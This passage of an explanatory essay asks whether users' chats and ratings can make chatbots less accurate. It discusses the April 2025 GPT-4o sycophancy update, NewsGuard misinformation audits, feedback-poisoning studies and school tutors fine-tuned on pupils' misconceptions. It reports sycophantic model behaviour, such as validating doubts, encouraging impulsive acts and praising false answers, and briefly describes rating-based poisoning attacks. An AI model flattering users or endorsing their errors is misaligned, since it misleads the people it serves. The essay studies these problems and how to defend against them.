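The medical licensing exam in the revised paper is closer to schoolwork. GPT-4's score fell 4.2 points, from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, while 12.2 percent of its answers changed. So at most 8.2 percent of its answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4 percent went from wrong to right. A teacher who checked only a few of the changed answers could have concluded that GPT-4 was getting much worse or that it was improving, depending on which ones they checked.

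Chen and colleagues note that a company can update a model using data and feedback from users as well as through design changes. Their study neither identifies user input as the cause of any result nor rules it out. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number questions moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's over the same three months, which would be odd if both models had been learning from the same public's mistakes. In Confino's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering…* (2023), Zou suggests that tuning a model for some tasks can have unintended effects on others, and says that outsiders don't know how the training data changed. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* also attributes such changes to developers' updates, since the models don't change without human intervention.

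### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest of these cases to the classroom worry, because ordinary users' reactions probably helped make a deployed chatbot worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how it happened.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. In preference training for each, it used several reward signals to measure whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The new update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

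OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a new signal can weaken an existing one because each signal's influence depends on its share of the total weight. In the earlier example with experts and users, the right answer lost its advantage once users' ratings had about 84 percent of the weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

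OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The results of its standard tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

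The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that the new signal rewarded in training. If people like being agreed with, a model will do better in such a trial the more it has learned to agree.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a great many people could have used the faulty version.

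In that first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including the use of ratings, may have contributed. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Without a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the new signal, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from users' ratings.

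OpenAI described mostly emotional harms. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative feelings. The company reported no measured fall in factual accuracy. A more agreeable model would presumably have endorsed pupils' misconceptions more often, so its accuracy may well have fallen when a pupil insisted on one. It could still have answered neutral questions about the seasons as well as before.

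The case supports the four premises only in part. The company used the input, training probably moved the model in the direction that users rewarded, and the updated model passed the checks before release. But the model learned a manner of responding rather than a factual error, and OpenAI noticed the change within three days. A factual error such as naming the wrong author for a minor poem would draw far fewer complaints.

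### The same questions a year later

Few studies have put the same factual questions to ChatGPT over a longer period. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. Accuracy was 76.5 percent in mid-2024 and 80 percent in mid-2025.

The improvement is small, and it doesn't show how one model changed over time, because the 2024 answers came from GPT-3.5 and the 2025 answers from GPT-5 mini. The newer model may also have been pretrained on more of the articles, since all of them were free online.

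The scores flatter both models, for much the same reason that the prime-number scores misled people. When a study had failed to support a hypothesis, ChatGPT recognised this only 13.6 percent of the time in 2024 and 16.4 percent in 2025. It said "true" to almost everything. One can work out how well that habit would do alone. If *s* is the share of hypotheses that the studies supported and *a* is ChatGPT's accuracy on those, then in 2025

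80 = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × 16.4

Since *a* can't exceed 100 percent, *s* must be at least 76 percent. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 percent, no more than four points below GPT-5 mini. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by assuming that a guesser would get half the questions right, which lowers the 80 percent to 60. That adjustment is too small, because most of the hypotheses are true.

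When ChatGPT was asked about each hypothesis ten times in 2025, it was right every time on 72.9 percent of them and wrong every time on 13.9 percent. It gave inconsistent answers on the remaining 13.2 percent, although the model and the question were the same. At a similar rate, two or three of twenty astronomy questions would get inconsistent answers. A teacher who asked each question once in September and once in March could therefore see the score move by a point or two even if the model hadn't changed.

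### False claims in the news

The longest-running series of audits comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading at the time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt. One asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes that it's true, and one comes from a user who wants to spread it.

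The clearest evidence of declining accuracy seems to be NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of their replies in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, so the increase in false claims may partly reflect their answering more prompts.

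The table adds figures for June 2025 from *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) and for July 2025 from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025). The shares of debunked claims for the two Augusts are 100% minus the other columns.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
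| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones. Whether they got worse depends on how one counts refusals. If a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 percent (NewsGuard, 2025). Among replies that gave an answer, the false share rose from 26 percent (18 in 69) to 35 percent. The second measure may matter more for a school, because a pupil may believe a confident false answer but can look elsewhere after getting none.

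NewsGuard blames the rise on web search, which supplied the chatbots with unreliable pages, some of them planted by propagandists. It doesn't mention training on users' chats. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also points to web access and to developers' decision to let chatbots answer more questions. It adds that both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts. Gemini's rate of false claims rose from 7 to 17 percent, while Claude's didn't change.

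Changes from month to month were almost as large as the change over the year. The combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July. NewsGuard suggests that July may have had fewer fast-moving news stories, which gave fact-checkers more time to publish something the chatbots could find. Each audit uses new claims, and recent audits have used only ten, so two unusually difficult claims could move the average by up to 20 points. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) used claims from one Russian propaganda network and found a failure rate of 24 percent. The difference between that rate and June's 40 percent reflects the choice of claims more than any change in the chatbots.

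The newer figures don't continue the steep rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28 percent of the time. That is lower than in August 2025, but NewsGuard had changed the claims, added a chatbot and tested newer versions of some existing ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) reports another audit, but the public summary gives no overall rate.

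NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most recent comparable test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

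The eleven chatbots also succeeded three quarters of the time in July 2025, but the tests differed too much for the match to mean much. NPR tested fewer chatbots on different stories and left out the prompts from users who want to spread a claim, which are designed to be hard to resist. It also counted a reply as a success only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so a reply that repeated the story and added a warning six paragraphs later failed.

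Comparing tools on the same day avoids much of this trouble. NPR ran the same questions through four search engines and counted how often each tool failed to challenge the false story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines' first pages of results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often than either. A same-day comparison can't show a trend, but it gives a teacher a fair idea of the alternatives.

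The wording of questions can also distort comparisons of accuracy over time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports on an audit of six chatbots that found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" about emerging news. If one year's questions contain more false assumptions than the next year's, the scores will differ even if the chatbots are identical.

Answers can also improve quickly without any new training. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots over five months. When its staff asked again a few days later, some of the answers were right, and these often cited newly published fact checks, which the chatbots had presumably found by searching the web. Other errors persisted after Full Fact published a correction. To tell whether a model's weights have become less accurate, a tester would have to turn web search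 off, ask the same questions each time and know which version was answering. NewsGuard's audits, which are meant to show what the public sees, meet none of these conditions.

According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on the same subjects. People can therefore make later models more accurate by writing corrections.

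## What protects large chatbots, and why a small course tutor is more exposed

A wrong answer in the training data has to get past the developer's safeguards before it can reach other users. These safeguards work well against one person's mistakes and against faults that spoil many answers at once, but much less well against a single wrong fact that many people believe. A school that trains its own tutor may have few of these safeguards.

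### Safeguards during training

A developer can limit how many ratings it counts from one account. Hillel and colleagues used 200 ratings to make a model favour claims about an imaginary animal. If the developer counted at most five ratings per account on any subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to do the same. But the limit wouldn't stop 200 pupils who each approve the same wrong author for a poem, because each pupil rates only once.

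Another option is to give reliable raters more weight. If raters judge independently and one of them is right with probability *r*, the best weight for that person's vote between two answers is

weight = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. Two raters at 90 percent would therefore outvote five at 60 percent by 4.39 to 2.03.

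Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the quality of student-generated content at scale*, compared 18 ways of combining ratings, using 77,297 university students' reviews of 12,803 learning materials made by other students. The students tended to rate too generously, so a simple mean or median failed to identify the poor materials. Methods that estimated the reliability of reviewers and the quality of reviews did better, but the researchers still saw a clear need for instructors to check the results.

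A rater's reliability is hard to estimate without an answer key. If the estimate depends on how often a rater agrees with the others, and most pupils believe the seasons are caused by Earth's distance from the sun, the few who know that Earth's tilt causes them will look unreliable. Mixing in some questions with known answers improves the estimates, but a pupil who is reliable about algebra may still be wrong about the seasons.

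A program can check the answers to some questions, for example by multiplying 7 by 8 or running a piece of code. A wrong answer then earns no reward, however many users like it. Explanations are harder to check. If a pupil asks whether July is a summer month in England and the model replies "Yes, because the Earth is closer to the Sun", a program that checks only for "yes" will reward the reply despite the wrong explanation.

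OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a reward for correct answers, fixed tests, gradual release and a return to the previous version, but it doesn't mention account limits or rater weighting. The company may use both without disclosing them, because publishing the details would help attackers.

### How an average score hides a wrong fact

Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly, a score of 90 percent. The next version gives the same answers except for three new errors, about a poem's author, a village's history and the dose of a rarely used medicine. Its score falls to 89.97 percent. A developer would be unlikely to stop a release over a drop of 0.03 percentage points, even though the wrong dose could be dangerous.

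The drop would also be smaller than the test's random variation. If the model is equally likely to get 200 of the questions right or wrong each time, the standard deviation of its score is

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1 questions

The score would therefore often change by more than three questions between two runs of the same model. An improvement elsewhere could also hide the errors. If the new version answered 50 more chemistry questions correctly, its score would rise to 90.47 percent.

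This example assumes that the test covers the three facts. If its 10,000 questions were a random sample from a million equally obscure facts, each fact would have a 1 percent chance of appearing, and the test would have a 97 percent chance of missing all three.

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to decide whether to block a release. Afterwards, it promised to treat hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. The new policy is an improvement, but it helps only if somebody notices the error.

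Comparing the two versions question by question is more sensitive than comparing their averages. A developer could ask each version every question ten times and look for questions that the old version always got right and the new one always gets wrong. If both versions had an even chance of answering a question correctly, this would happen about once in a million times. The three errors would stand out if the test covered them.

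### Tests aimed at one misconception

A better way to find a particular error is to write questions that test for it. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for algebra. Its software generates linear equations of 16 types and solves them either correctly or with one of 20 common mistakes, such as expanding 3(*x* + 4) as 3*x* + 4 instead of 3*x* + 12.

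They measured separately how often a model made a given mistake, how often it was right on the types of problem where that mistake was possible, and how often it was right on the others. The mistake with brackets is possible in two of the 16 types. A model that always made it but was otherwise perfect would average 87.5 percent, which would look like fairly good algebra, even though it would score 0 percent on those two types and 100 percent on the rest.

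A similar test for the seasons could ask, in separate conversations:

- why summer is warmer than winter
- whether tilt or distance causes the seasons
- in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun
- why Australia has summer in December
- for comments on an essay by a pupil who is sure that distance is the cause

The variety matters because a planted error can show up in two-option questions but not in open ones, as the one about Hillel and colleagues' imaginary animal did. An error can also show up only with users who seem easy to mislead.

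Developers need to know which misconceptions to test for. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) proposes using language models to find them in the materials and student responses of large courses. A developer could also search each new batch of training data for claims that many users repeat, and write test questions about them. This could catch an error in a worksheet that no teacher had reported.

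### Gradual release and going back

Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the harm from obvious faults, but rare errors are likely to go unnoticed. If 3,000 pupils a year ask about the minor poem, about 58 ask each week, so a one-week trial with 1 percent of users would probably include one such question or none.

The student who asks may not notice the error either. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and distinguished errors that students can easily spot from wrong explanations that sound convincing. The researchers worried more about the convincing explanations, because students could learn wrong ideas from them without knowing it. A thumbs-down button does little to catch these errors, since students who believe an explanation have no reason to report it.

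If a company finds a serious problem, it can restore the previous version. This removes every error that the new weights introduced, including those nobody has found. However, the bad examples are still in the training data, and the next version may learn the same errors unless the company finds and removes those examples.

### A tutor trained on one course

Suppose a school fine-tunes a small open model on 2,000 replies from its old chatbot, and 300 of them, or 15 percent, endorse the distance theory. The same 300 replies would make up 0.003 percent of a company's 10 million examples.

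Unrelated text does little to dilute an error, as in Souly and colleagues' poisoning attack, so the share of wrong examples on the same subject matters more than the total amount of text. The effect would therefore not necessarily be 5,000 times smaller. The numbers of correct examples in the table are invented.

| Training data | Wrong examples | Correct examples on the same subject | Share of the subject that is wrong |
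|---|---|---|---|
| School tutor, 2,000 examples, the seasons | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Large chatbot, 10 million examples, the seasons | 300 | 30,000 | 1% |
| Large chatbot, 10 million examples, a minor poem | 300 | 0 | 100% |

The school's model already knows something about the seasons from pretraining, so 75 percent wrong examples don't mean 75 percent wrong answers.

Nobody seems to have tested this exact mixture, but the algebra experiments come fairly close. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained three small models until they solved at least 90 percent of problems correctly, then trained them on examples of a single misconception. The models began to fail on problems where they applied the mistake and it didn't belong. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), an earlier, similar study, reports that overall accuracy was 64.1 percent after 100 examples of one mistake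 with brackets and 19.8 percent after 3,200.

Those examples all contained the same mistake, whereas 85 percent of the school's examples are correct or about something else. In the newer study, adding correct solutions, even just one for every four wrong ones, greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on problems where the mistake could not occur. But the models still made the mistake at least 90 percent of the time on problems where it could. By analogy, the school's other 1,700 examples might well keep the tutor accurate on chemistry without correcting its mistake about the seasons.

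Training on ten misconceptions together did no such harm. Accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent, perhaps because the models learned to tell different kinds of error apart. A school may not see the same gain, because a model can reproduce ten incompatible mistakes and also solve the same problems correctly only if its instructions indicate which to do. A folder of pupils' answers usually has no labels that would provide those instructions.

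A single class may also produce too few examples to teach a misconception. With 80 examples of each, the models reliably learned only one of the ten misconceptions. When trained on only the wrong final answers, without the steps, they reproduced the intended mistakes less than 30 percent of the time, even after hundreds of examples. Most school quizzes record only final answers. Even so, accuracy fell in the models trained on final answers for ten misconceptions.

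### Whose words the tutor learns

Whether a model is trained on the pupils' words or the tutor's makes a large difference. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, on 648 biology tutoring conversations. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common false beliefs.

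| Training | Score when several answers can be right |
|---|---|
| None on these conversations | 50.4% |
| To write the tutor's words | 52.4% |
| To write the student's words | 36.1% |
| To write the student's words, between special markers | 44.7% |

The conversations were the same in each case, which is good evidence for loss masking. The markers were meant to separate imitation of a student from ordinary answers, but they recovered only part of the loss.

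Training on the tutor's words can still go wrong if the tutor agrees with students too readily. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) found that models trained to encourage students and penalized for discouraging remarks more often affirmed false statements. Its example is a tutor that praises a student for saying that ice freezes at 32°C. Training on pupils' ratings could easily give a school's tutor the same habit, especially without a separate reward for accuracy.

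Poor spelling is much less of a problem than wrong answers. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama 2 7B scored 85.7 on questions about short passages after training on clean data. It scored 79.0 when researchers replaced 20 percent of the training answers with unrelated ones, and 86.9 when they instead put typing errors into the passages at the same rate. The results for wrong answers were erratic (52.2 at 30 percent and 73.9 at 40 percent), so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but wrong answers did more harm than typing errors in most of the tests.

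No single percentage of wrong answers is safe everywhere. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) fine-tuned a program that decides whether a stored answer fits a new question. Training helped when fewer than about 30 percent of the labels were wrong and did harm above that. But the researchers flipped labels at random, while the school's errors are concentrated in one topic. Only 15 percent of the school's data is wrong overall, but three quarters of its data about the seasons is wrong.

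### How accurate students' own materials are

Universities have long used students' work to teach other students, which researchers call learnersourcing. On PeerWise, a free website, students write multiple-choice questions with explanations, and their classmates answer, rate and discuss them. These systems mostly share the questions rather than train a model on them, but they show how often students make mistakes and how often others notice.

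*Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (Bates, Galloway and colleagues, 2013) examined 602 questions from first-year physics courses at Edinburgh. About 5 percent were wrong or seriously flawed, and other students had pointed out the fault in more than half of those, leaving fewer than 15 faulty questions unflagged. The paper cites an earlier biochemistry study in which over 90 percent of questions were correct and students identified about half of the wrong ones.

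Galloway and Burns (2014), in *Doing it for themselves*, found a wrong answer in 4 percent of 420 chemistry questions that staff had not actively moderated. Students' quality ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' (correlation 0.283), partly because the experts also scored things such as the level of thinking a question required. Low ratings would therefore be a poor way to find wrong answers. Comments are more useful, but a school that trained a chatbot on only the questions and official answers would leave out the corrections in them.

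Ordinary chats probably contain more mistakes. The PeerWise students wrote for marks after training sessions, and the physics students typically spent one to two hours on a question.

RiPPLE, another platform, has students check materials before others use them. According to *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), several students rate each item on its accuracy, clarity, relevance and teaching value. Automatic checks can help with some of this, though *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) found that they mostly measured features such as readability rather than correctness. Language models have improved a lot since then.

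Huang, Hancock and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting student-authored questions for summative assessments*, combined a trial with a short expert check. They had biochemistry students answer 702 questions, most of them by students, and calculated for each

discrimination = share correct in the top third of students − share correct in the bottom third

When the official answer is wrong, good students tend to lose the mark. If only 10 percent of the top third choose the official answer, compared with 35 percent of the bottom third, the difference is −0.25, well below the 0.2 that the researchers required. The method would miss an error that the best students share, so an academic also confirmed that each selected question had one correct answer. In the exam that followed, the students' questions performed as well as those written by academics.

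*Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (Pădurean, Liut and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging results from training AI on students' explanations. Students in a beginners' programming course explained the faults in 30 short programs, and an expert judged 77.3 percent of a sample of these explanations correct. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on 1,903 of the students' explanations.

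| Source of the explanation | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 3.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, simple prompt | 56.7% correct | 55.0% correct |
| Original model, prompt designed by experts | 71.7% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, simple prompt | 86.7% | 88.3% |

Both fine-tuned models were more accurate than the students they learned from. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that shorter replies left less room for error. Another possible reason is that the students' mistakes varied, while the correct explanations of each program agreed. But the test used the same 30 programs as in training, and the models could see a corrected version of each one. A tutor explaining the seasons wouldn't normally have the right answer in its context.

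### What teachers, schools and developers can do

A teacher can worry less about a mistake one pupil types than about one a whole year group copies. A wrong name on a popular worksheet can produce hundreds of identical errors, and correcting the worksheet prevents more of them. Pupils should also look up a disputed fact before giving a reply a thumbs down, because the rating may count against a correct answer and override their opt-out from training.

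For most schools, the safest tutor is one with fixed weights that searches documents the staff have checked and can correct. If a school fine-tunes a model, it should train only on the tutor's words and keep the old version.

The school should also have a teacher read some of the examples first, a check that works better on a small collection. A random sample of 100 from the school's 2,000 examples would contain about 15 that endorse the distance theory. A sample of the same size from the company's 10 million would have only a 0.3 percent chance of containing even one. The teacher should be someone who teaches the subject, because they still have to recognise the mistake.

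The developer of a large chatbot can't read everything users write, but it can count how many separate accounts make the same unusual claim. Account limits and reliability weights don't remove such a claim, because each user making it may be honest and generally well informed. The developer can check the most frequent of these claims against good sources, correct or remove the bad examples, and test the new model on those subjects before releasing it.
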